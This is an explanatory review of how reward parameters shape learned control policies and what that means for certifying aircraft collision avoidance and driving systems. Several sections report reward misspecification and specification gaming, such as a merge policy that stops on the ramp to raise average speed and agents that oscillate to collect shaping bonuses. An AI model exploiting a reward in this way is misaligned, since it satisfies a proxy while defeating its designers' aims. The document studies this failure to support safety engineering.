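# Certifying learned control policies that depend on reward parameters: aircraft collision avoidance and other safety-critical control

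## Background: learned controllers, collision avoidance and certification

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. Engineers write a reward function that scores each action the controller takes, and a computer searches for the policy that earns the highest total score. A policy is a rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. The reward function contains a few numbers, called reward parameters, that engineers set before training, such as the penalty for issuing an alert. A poor choice of just one reward parameter can make the policy useless.

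Certification is the process by which a public authority decides whether a system is safe enough to put into service. In aviation, this process developed around software that people write by hand to meet a list of requirements, so learned policies fit it awkwardly. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good example because engineers have tackled the same task with a computed lookup table, a neural network that compresses the table, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Only the lookup table has so far become an international standard.

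### Markov decision processes, policies and training

Most of this work starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions that follow one another under uncertainty. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, give the usual form, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is a snapshot of everything the model keeps track of. For vertical manoeuvres, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, that means the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical rates, the previous advisory, and the time left until they lose horizontal separation.
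- A is the set of actions, here the advisories the system can issue, including none.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
- R is the reward at each step. In collision avoidance the rewards are nearly all negative: a large penalty for a near-collision, small ones for bothering the pilot.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. With γ = 0.95 and one decision a second, a penalty due in 20 seconds counts for about 36% of its face value now.

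"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The state must therefore include the previous advisory so that the model can penalize a change of direction.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) illustrates a Markov decision process (MDP) with three states and two actions. Action A in state 2 leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.4. The transition from state 3 to state 2 under action B carries a penalty of 10. A good policy balances the available rewards against the chance of moving towards that penalty. The collision avoidance version has the same structure but may need as many as 10 million states. Real sensors are also noisy and never give the aircraft's exact state, so the system uses a probability distribution over possible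 states. This extension is called a partially observable MDP.

A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state. To compare actions, designers use the Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Anyone who knows the best achievable Q-values has the best policy too: in each state, take the action with the largest one.

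For a small enough problem, a computer can store a Q-value for every state and action in a table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of variables. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. In the common version, the deep Q-network, the program runs the controller in a simulator and stores the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ at each step. It then draws stored steps at random and adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves closer to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted best value the network currently predicts from the next state. Because this target contains the network's own estimate, training can be unstable, and practitioners have devised several techniques to stabilize it.

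A training run is one execution of this process and produces one policy. Each run involves random choices, including the network's initial values and the samples drawn from stored experience, which are fixed by a number called the random seed. Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, point out that two runs with identical parameters can produce policies that behave differently. A set of reward parameters therefore does not determine a single policy, and evidence about the policy trained with one seed may not apply to the policy trained with another.

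A frozen policy no longer learns once it is in service. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a frozen model is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Its mistakes are therefore systematic, recurring whenever the same input does, and its probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. The randomness comes from the traffic the aircraft meets, so a failure rate measured on one population of encounters depends on both the policy and that population.

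### TCAS and its replacement

Air traffic control normally keeps aircraft apart. Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection and is most active in the final minute before two aircraft would meet. The aircraft being controlled is called the ownship, and the other is called the intruder.

Airliners use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Congress required after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. About 30,000 aircraft worldwide carry it, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024). TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and reassesses the threat every second. A traffic advisory is an alert to look for another aircraft and requires no manoeuvre. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend, or limit or hold vertical speed, typically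 issued 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

TCAS chooses resolution advisories using a large set of hand-written rules. In outline, it extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small. If they are, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and their crews follow its advisories.

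Three terms recur in the studies of these systems.

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Researchers count NMACs instead of collisions so that a simulator can treat aircraft as points. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it.

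The alert rate is the share of encounters in which the system issues a resolution advisory, meaning that it advises a manoeuvre.

A reversal is a switch between "climb" and "descend" advisories during an encounter. Pilots distrust reversals, and designers try to make them rare but not to eliminate them. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, while the second crew followed TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues conclude that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic of the time did not allow it.

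Engineers later patched that case, but any patch to TCAS is hard to assess. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a system with many partly tuned parameters and heuristic rules "whose justification has been lost". Even a small change needs extensive analysis because it can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. As traffic has grown denser, the rules have produced more unwanted alerts. They also suit only aircraft that can climb and descend quickly.

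The FAA therefore commissioned the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which takes its advisories from a numeric table that a computer optimises against a probabilistic model and a set of costs. Within the ACAS X family, ACAS Xa is the replacement for TCAS on large aircraft, and ACAS Xo handles special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. ACAS Xu is for large uncrewed aircraft and can order turns as well as climbs and descents. ACAS sXu is for smaller drones, and ACAS Xr, still in development, is for helicopters and new kinds of air taxi.

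ACAS X has been slow to replace TCAS II. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US and European regulators now permit ACAS X operations, but AIN (2026) still lists TCAS II version 7.1 as the latest standard for installed systems. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require operators to upgrade from TCAS to ACAS Xa, according to a House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee summary (2026). As of November 2026, the House and Senate had not yet passed a common text.

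### Safety against nuisance

A collision avoidance system must limit unnecessary advisories as well as prevent NMACs. If preventing NMACs were the only aim, the system could issue an advisory whenever another aircraft came near, but this would make the aircraft impractical to fly. An advisory takes the aircraft off its cleared path, and once the air traffic controller knows of it, they must stop giving that crew instructions. The manoeuvre may also create a new conflict with a third aircraft. Over time, unnecessary advisories can make pilots less likely to follow the necessary ones, since, as Kuchar and Drumm (2007) warn in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, false alarms can lead pilots to lose trust in the system and ignore it.

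TCAS already has this problem. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures that pose no collision risk. In over four years of US monitoring data, about half of all resolution advisories occurred when aircraft safely passed each other with a deliberate 500 feet of vertical separation under visual rules. Suchy reproduces the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of a nuisance advisory as an alert that the system issued according to specification when there was no risk of collision. Suchy adds that such alerts are unnecessary only in hindsight.

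A learning algorithm does not account for the pilot's patience unless the reward function does. A simulated pilot who always obeys will keep obeying however many pointless alerts it receives, so a policy that alerts constantly scores very well on the NMAC count. Cone and colleagues found that many of their trained policies alerted in close to 100% of encounters, which kept NMACs down but made the policies worthless. The reward function therefore needs a penalty for alerting, and the size of that penalty is important.

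### What certification asks for

The certifying authorities are the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. For collision avoidance, two standards bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, first agree on minimum performance standards with manufacturers, pilots, air traffic controllers and the regulators. Besides performance requirements, the standards include the decision logic, as pseudocode for TCAS and as Julia code for ACAS X. The FAA then issues a technical standard order that specifies how manufacturers must build compliant units, and separately approves the installation on each aircraft type.

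In the FAA's usage, validation means checking that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification means checking that the design meets them. A program can pass verification and still be dangerous because a requirement was missing. Überlingen is close to an example, because the logic lacked a reversal that the situation called for. Researchers often use "validation" more loosely, for any testing of the whole system in simulation or in flight.

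The amount of evidence the authority wants depends on how severe a failure would be. The FAA's current guidance for large aeroplanes is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a 1988 version. It sorts failure conditions into five classes. The last column of the table below adds the design assurance level (DAL) that industry normally pairs with each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
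|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

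The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, and the FAA says that a purely quantitative argument is generally insufficient for such conditions because the calculations are uncertain. The guidance describes one acceptable way to comply and does not bind applicants.

The 10⁻⁹ figure limits how often a failure condition may arise per hour of flight. It is not the NMAC rate that a collision avoidance system has to reach. An encounter that working equipment fails to resolve instead counts toward the risk ratio, which compares encounters with and without the system.

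Pai explains that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid giving software a failure probability. Hardware wears out and breaks at a rate engineers can estimate, while a software error is in the code from the first day. Exhaustive testing of complex systems is impossible or impractical, so authorities instead accept development assurance, which consists of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The DAL (Pai and the FAA say "development" where others say "design") sets how rigorous those activities must be. Level A software gets more reviews, more independent checking and more thorough tests than level D software.

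A frozen policy does not fit neatly into either treatment, because it is deterministic, like code, but engineers judge it by statistics, as they would a hardware part. Pai expects regulators to ask for both an assurance level and a probability target for machine-learned components. The industry guidelines are still in preparation.

### From requirements to rewards

Development assurance depends on documented links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that shows the code meets it. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction. The links can be lost over time, as they were for some TCAS rules whose justification is no longer known. An engineer can still read such a rule, see when it fires and argue about whether it should.

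A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning has no readable rules. It is a network of many numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The nearest thing to a human-written specification is the reward function, which is a stand-in for the requirements. A requirement might be that the system shall prevent collisions without disrupting normal operations. The untuned reward function that Cone and colleagues started from assigns a penalty of 1 to an NMAC and 0.01 to each step of alerting, which makes one NMAC as bad as a hundred steps of alerting. That ratio does not appear in any requirement, and no one could derive it from a requirement's text.

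A policy can also satisfy a stand-in in ways its designers did not intend. Cone and colleagues penalize the policy for reversals and for ceasing an alert. Without the second penalty, a policy could drop its advisory for one time step and then order the opposite manoeuvre. The pilot would experience a reversal, but the policy would not be penalized for one. The designers anticipated this loophole, but a certification authority would want to know about any they missed.

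Ordinary software methods can verify that the training program computes the reward correctly. They do not show that a policy that scores well on the reward meets the requirement, or that a training run with a particular random seed produced a policy that scores well everywhere it matters. In practice, engineers train a policy, measure its near mid-air collisions, alerts and reversals in simulation, change the reward parameters and try again, so most of the evidence concerns measured behaviour rather than the reward.

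This does not rule out certifying such systems. The ACAS X table also comes from a reward function, which engineers tuned by repeated simulation, and the FAA has issued a technical standard order for it. But the table is fixed and anyone can inspect it entry by entry, and its optimisation does not depend on a random seed. Katz and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop ACAS X, describe alternatives such as deep reinforcement learning as "often brittle" and say they need careful tuning before anyone can rely on them.

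## How reward parameters become behaviour: an alerting example and the driving studies

The effect of an alert penalty of 0.01 depends on the penalty for an NMAC, how long an alert lasts and how much risk the alert removes. A single-decision problem with hypothetical numbers shows how these factors combine.

### A single decision

Suppose an intruder is approaching, and the system must either alert now or stay silent for the rest of the encounter. An NMAC costs 1. An alert costs c for each one-second step and lasts T steps. The probability of an NMAC is p if the system stays silent and q if it alerts. Silence therefore has an expected cost of p, alerting has an expected cost of q + cT, and the best policy alerts when

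p − q > cT

The left side is the risk that the alert removes, and the right side is the price of the alert. For an alert of 20 seconds, three values of c give three very different policies:

| Alert penalty c | Alert-seconds that cost as much as one NMAC | Risk an alert must remove to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.0007 | about 1,430 | 0.014 |
| 0.0000136 | about 74,000 | about 0.0003 |

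The middle column gives the number of 20-second alerts that are as bad as one NMAC. It is five for c = 0.01, the penalty Cone and colleagues used before tuning, and nearly 3,700 for c = 0.0000136. Take an encounter in which a manoeuvre would cut the probability of an NMAC from 5% to 1%. The policy for c = 0.01 does not alert, because it counts an alert as worse than the 0.04 of risk it would remove. The policies for the two smaller penalties do alert. Few designers would choose to accept a 5% chance of an NMAC here, but a designer who set c to 0.01 could not tell from the number alone that they had done so.

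Only the ratio of the penalties matters here, so penalties of 100 and 1 give the same best policy as penalties of 1 and 0.01. The discount factor γ also affects the trade-off, because the alert is penalised immediately and the NMAC later. With γ = 0.95 and an NMAC 20 seconds away, the threshold for c = 0.01 rises from 0.2 to about 0.36. An engineer who changes γ to make training more stable therefore also changes how much risk the system tolerates.

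A real system decides again every second whether to alert, so it can wait and alert later, when the risk is clearer. The full calculation therefore compares Q-values instead of two fixed probabilities, but the trade-off is the same.

### Where the policy changes

For the encounter in which an alert reduces risk by 0.04, the critical value of the penalty c is 0.04 / 20 = 0.002. Lowering c from 0.01 to 0.0021 therefore changes nothing in that encounter, but lowering it to 0.0019 causes the system to alert.

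Every MDP with finitely many states and actions behaves like this. A fixed policy's total cost is its expected number of NMACs times the NMAC penalty, plus its expected number of alert steps times the alert penalty. This cost is linear in the penalties, so comparing any two policies means checking a linear inequality. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that when the reward depends on one parameter, the parameter's range splits into intervals. One policy is optimal throughout each interval, and the optimal policy switches at the critical points between them. With several reward parameters, the intervals become regions with flat sides.

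The borders of such a region can be computed. *An Inverse Method for Policy-Iteration Based Algorithms* (2009) starts from a policy that is optimal for one setting of the parameters. For every state and every alternative action, the algorithm derives an inequality that holds when the alternative is no better than the policy's action. The same policy is optimal for any parameter setting that satisfies all these inequalities. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses similar inequalities to find all the policies that could be optimal when the reward is uncertain. For an exactly solved policy, an engineer can therefore in principle calculate how far a penalty could move before any advisory changed.

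*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines how abrupt the switches are. Xu had language models in mind, but the core theorems apply to any discounted MDP that meets mild continuity conditions. Small changes in the reward make only small changes in the optimal Q-values. If two reward functions never differ by more than δ at any step, their optimal Q-values never differ by more than δ / (1 − γ), which is 20δ when γ = 0.95.

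The best action, however, can change after an arbitrarily small change in reward. Xu's proof starts from a state in which two actions tie and raises the Q-value of one of them by a small amount ε. It then works backwards through the Bellman equation, which relates each Q-value to the immediate reward and the best value available from the next state, to find a reward function that would produce the raised value. That reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, which can be made as small as desired, but the policy in that state still switches from one action to the other.

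Xu's bound on the Q-values implies that if the best action's Q-value in a state exceeds the second-best action's by more than 2δ / (1 − γ), no reward change of size δ can alter the choice there. A collision avoidance policy cannot have this margin in every state. Altitude and vertical speed vary continuously, so alerting and silence must tie at some boundary between the states where alerting is clearly right and those where silence is clearly right, and changing c moves that boundary.

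When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, learning errors matter as much as changes in the reward, because a deep Q-network only estimates Q-values and a small error can reverse their order. In an encounter with no collision risk, silence incurs no penalty, while a 20-second alert with c = 0.0000136 incurs about 0.0003 of the NMAC penalty. To stay silent, the network must correctly rank two Q-values that differ by only that amount. If it can drop the alert after one second without further penalty, the gap shrinks to 0.0000136. With c = 0.01, the gap for the full alert is 0.2, which leaves far more room for error.

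A low alert penalty may be right for safety, but it makes the expected rewards for alerting and staying silent nearly equal in the harmless encounters that designers most want the system to ignore. The policy's choice between them can then depend on the random seed. This could partly explain why training runs with identical parameters produce policies that behave differently, though the example cannot show how much it explains.

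Xu proves that entropy regularisation removes the jumps. This technique rewards the policy for choosing somewhat randomly, so it splits its probability between actions of nearly equal value and shifts that split gradually as the reward changes. But the policy then sometimes takes the worse action, and an avionics system that ordered a climb in one encounter and a descent in an identical one would be hard to defend. If engineers make the policy always take its most probable action, the jumps return.

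The alert rate can change smoothly with the penalty c even when the advisory in a single encounter switches abruptly, because the rate averages over many encounters, each with its own critical value of c. A smooth curve of alert rate against c is therefore poor evidence that the advisory in any particular encounter is stable.

### Potential-based shaping

Some changes to a reward function leave the best policy alone. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found another, which has become the standard safe way to give a learning algorithm hints. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

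F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is higher nearer the goal, the learner gets an immediate reward for progress in a task whose real reward comes only at the end.

The extra rewards don't change the best policy because they cancel. In their discounted sum over an episode, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero in the states that end an episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total reward changes by this same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, since any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the MDP. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the original theorem covers tasks that continue indefinitely or end in an absorbing state, and that later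 work extended it to finite-horizon tasks.

Alert and reversal penalties do not have this form. Two encounters may begin and end in the same states but contain 5 and 20 seconds of alerting. The alert penalty totals 5c for the first and 20c for the second, whereas a potential would have to give both the same total. For example, suppose every state with an active alert had a potential of −k. Ignoring discounting, the policy would lose k when the alert began, lose nothing while it lasted and regain k when it ended, so the alert would add no net penalty.

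A potential cannot express a reversal penalty either. If it penalized a switch from "climb" to "descend", it would have to give an equal bonus for the switch from "descend" to "climb", and designers want to discourage both. These penalties are meant to change which policy is best, so designers have to choose their size and cannot use an invariance theorem to avoid that choice.

Potential-based shaping can still be used to speed up training once the penalties are settled, although the theorem does not guarantee that it will. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that the invariance results establish that shaping does not harm the task solution, but not whether it helps. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why it might. A learner that receives shaping rewards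 makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial Q-values, so a good potential is like a good first guess at those values.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the choice of shaping potential affects learning. They ran 160 training runs, ten seeds per condition, in which an agent with a limited view had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. In one version, a strip of lava with a single gap blocked the way, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. There, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance gave no detectable gain over no shaping and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training.

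The agents die because the formula gives them a bonus for stepping into lava. The potential is negative everywhere except in the final states, where it must be zero, so stepping into lava raises it. Halfway to the goal this bonus is about 0.5, against about 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode the bonuses and penalties balance out, and walking into lava is never optimal, but an agent early in training has not learned that yet. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus for getting closer to the goal, with no matching penalty for moving away. An agent could collect about as much by stepping back and forth between two squares as by reaching the goal, and no agent learned the task in 20 runs with this bonus.

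*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning have used direct shaping rewards instead of potentials, with no guarantee that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Exchange rates in driving rewards

Researchers who train driving policies have to balance safety against progress along the road, much as designers of collision avoidance balance it against disturbing the pilot with alerts. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications and studied ten of them in detail, writing to the original researchers for information missing from the publications. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward of three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and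 one in which it stays parked.

Almost anyone would rank the parked car above the crash, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher score. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to road standards. For example, the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage and 2 for straying fully into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route, the crash scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0.

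A completed trip scores 1,003, so a policy that can finish safely scores higher by finishing than by crashing. But when it cannot finish safely, for example because of bad weather or incomplete training, setting off still scores higher than not setting off.

The two remaining reward functions rank the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would tolerate. They looked for the indifference point, the probability p of success at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

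G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a trip. One of the two comes from a project on crossing intersections with a blocked view. It charges 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of about 20 metres that takes four seconds. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and a car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1. Solving for p gives

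p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

which is about five successful crossings for every crash. Five crossings and one half-crossing cover 0.11 kilometres. Under this reward function, then, a car that crashes once every 110 metres is as good as one that never moves.

This calculation leaves out discounting, as Knox and colleagues do throughout. Repeating it with the project's discount factor of 0.99 per step gives about 0.14 kilometres, so the omission makes little difference here. The result comes from how the reward weighs collisions against delay. It penalises a collision as much as 1,000 steps of delay, or 200 seconds, which is not far from the 100 alert-seconds per NMAC in the untuned alerting example.

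The other reward function breaks even at 1.02 kilometres per collision, the strictest of the nine. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. A policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still break even. The figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but other assumptions would hardly change them by a factor of 2,000.

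There is a practical argument for lenient penalties. A policy drives badly early in training, and if collisions are penalised heavily, it may correctly learn that its best option is to stay still. It then gathers no experience and never improves. One of the comparison methods in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) is an extreme case. Its reward is −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, so a parked car already has the best possible score. Knox and colleagues accept that learners can get stuck in this way. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the collision penalty from a small value to its proper one as the driving improves. Either would keep the needs of training separate from the decision about acceptable risk. The projects they reviewed mixed the two. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly included hints about how to drive, such as a reward for staying near the centre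 of the lane. Eight of the ten projects studied in detail did so, and none of the eight explained which parts of the reward were hints and which were the real objective.

The threshold in the alerting example, p − q = cT, is also an indifference point, so designers of a collision avoidance system could run this check before any training. They could ask pilots and controllers how much risk justifies a manoeuvre in a few typical encounters, then compare their answers with those implied by the proposed penalties.

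### Wrong weights and wrong measurements

A reward function can give its terms the wrong weights or measure the wrong things. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared these errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They defined a "true" reward for each of four simulated tasks (controlling road traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid) and built nine flawed versions of these rewards. They then trained policies on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. For each flawed version, they also varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

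Five of the nine flawed rewards produced policies that did badly on the true reward. In four of these cases, performance on the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the clearest example, a policy controls some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The true reward depended on average commuting time, but the flawed one used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones learned to keep their car stopped on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the motorway keep moving fast. This raised the average speed but made the average commute longer.

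Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, the same kind of error as a badly chosen alert penalty. Pan and colleagues list only one of these four as harmful, a traffic reward that penalized lane changes too lightly. This is mildly reassuring for anyone tuning penalties, but the sample is small, and one of the apparently harmless rewards looks worse in another of their experiments. In Riverraid, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no damage as the networks grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell.

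Their other two categories also have counterparts in collision avoidance. Four of the flawed rewards measured the wrong thing, and three of those did harm. A penalty on seconds of alerting has the same weakness, because designers care about disruption to the crew and to air traffic control, and a short alert at a bad moment may disrupt more than a long one in empty sky. The remaining flawed reward, which measured traffic speed only near the merge, also did harm. A reward computed in simulation over a limited set of encounters is open to the same objection.

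Checking that the flawed and true rewards were correlated would not have caught most of these failures, because the two were positively correlated in three of the four environments, even for policies that had learned to exploit the difference. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much their actions differed from a trusted policy's. Every detector they report did little better than chance on at least one task.

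### Tuning by trial and error

All eight driving teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had set their rewards by trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at what it did and adjusted the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used a deliberately small task to study what this process does to the reward function. An agent on a grid must eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

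Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 combinations of these four numbers, training ten agents on each with a basic learning algorithm. They ranked the combinations by the agents' true score, then changed one of the algorithm's settings and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 and 0.11 between two learning rates (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). A smaller test with 107 reward functions and four algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

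These figures probably overstate the problem for a finished controller. The true score in this experiment adds up performance over all of training, so a reward function that leads to a good policy slowly ranks below one that gets there fast. Certification concerns only the frozen policy at the end. Some of the gaps are still too large to dismiss. One reward function averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 points with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. The fact that reward parameters worked well in one training setup is weak evidence that they will work well in another, and upgrading the learning algorithm may mean tuning them again.

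Booth and colleagues also gave the task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of the reward functions they submitted, 53% failed to encode the task, meaning that even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of these worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. Of the 22 participants whose work allowed the comparison, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward function that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

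The usual mistake was to grade each situation by how good it seemed and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the other two situations. Under this reward function, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Alert penalties also add up over time, so a designer can make the same mistake by considering how bad one second of alerting is without multiplying by the length of an alert and the number of alerts.

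### Tuning rewards and learning settings together

If the best reward parameters depend on the learning algorithm's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and discount factor), it makes sense to search for both at once. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) did this for four simulated control tasks in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. An outer program proposes reward weights and hyperparameters, and an inner one trains a policy with them and reports how well it does the task. The outer program judges the policy by a separate measure of success, such as the distance a robot walks, rather than the reward the policy collected. It tests many candidates with short training runs and gives longer runs only to the promising ones.

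To see how the parameters interact, Dierkes and colleagues first mapped a simple moon-landing task exhaustively. For each pair of one reward weight and one hyperparameter, they tried 100 values of each and trained with ten seeds per combination, for a total of 100,000 training runs per map. The weights that worked depended on the hyperparameters, and some of the borders between success and failure were sharp. Some ranges of weights did badly with every hyperparameter value tested. These borders mark where learning stops working, so unlike the critical points of an exactly solved MDP, they can lie well inside a region where the best policy does not change.

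The gains from joint tuning were largest on the harder tasks. For a simulated humanoid robot trained with an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic, the median scores were:

| What the search tuned | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (published settings) | 3,273 |
| Hyperparameters only | 4,881 |
| Reward weights only | 5,284 |
| Both | 6,033 |

With the reward weights picked at random and only the hyperparameters optimised, the search reached 5,913, so most of the improvement over tuning hyperparameters alone came from letting the weights vary at all. On the two easier tasks, joint tuning mostly matched the better of the separate searches, though it did slightly worse with one algorithm on one task. The computation was modest for this kind of search, equivalent to 80 full training runs for Soft Actor-Critic.

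Dierkes and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the score from its average, to favour consistent policies. For the humanoid, this cut the typical variation from 12% to 1% without lowering the score. This variation is between episodes of a single policy, so it does not measure how much policies trained with different seeds would differ. The search did average each candidate's score over three seeds, and the final results come from ten new seeds, which guards against picking a setting that was lucky once.

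Walking distance is a single number, so the outer program's task is easy. Collision avoidance has at least two measures of success, the NMAC count and the alert rate, so the outer program needs a rule for trading one against the other. Automated tuning can find reward parameters that suit a given rule, but people still have to choose the rule. The rule is easier to discuss than a reward parameter because it concerns quantities that pilots and regulators already use.

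### Automated reward design

Since 2025, much of the work on reward design has used language models to carry out the trial and error. In *RF-Agent* (2026), the model receives the code of a reward function and a training record that includes success rates and the value of each reward component over time. It then rewrites the function or adjusts its weights, and the cycle repeats. *R^2E* (2026) divides the work among several roles, some exploring new designs and others refining the best so far. It does not settle how to decide when to stop the search. This is a serious gap for a safety case, because every further round selects for success in the same simulator and raises the chance that the winning design exploits a quirk of that simulator.

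*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives failure rates on 20 robot-hand tasks for two earlier systems that generate reward functions. With Eureka, one of the best-known, 21.2% of the generated functions made the optimisation collapse, and 10.4% led to specification gaming, in which the policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. With URDP, a newer system, the rates were 12.6% and 4.7%. Specification gaming is the more dangerous failure because the high reward can hide it, whereas a collapsed training run is easy to spot.

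These systems can also add the kinds of bonus that, according to shaping theory, can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and notes that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a driving system called Revolve, in which a language model writes candidate reward functions as Python code and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best. The resulting functions can be effective but odd, with complex conditions and time-dependent terms, and brittle if the code is overfitted. TCAS already has rules whose justification nobody remembers. Revolve's method would produce parameters that never had one, and a reviewer who asked why a reward function contained a particular number might learn only that the policy scored higher with it.

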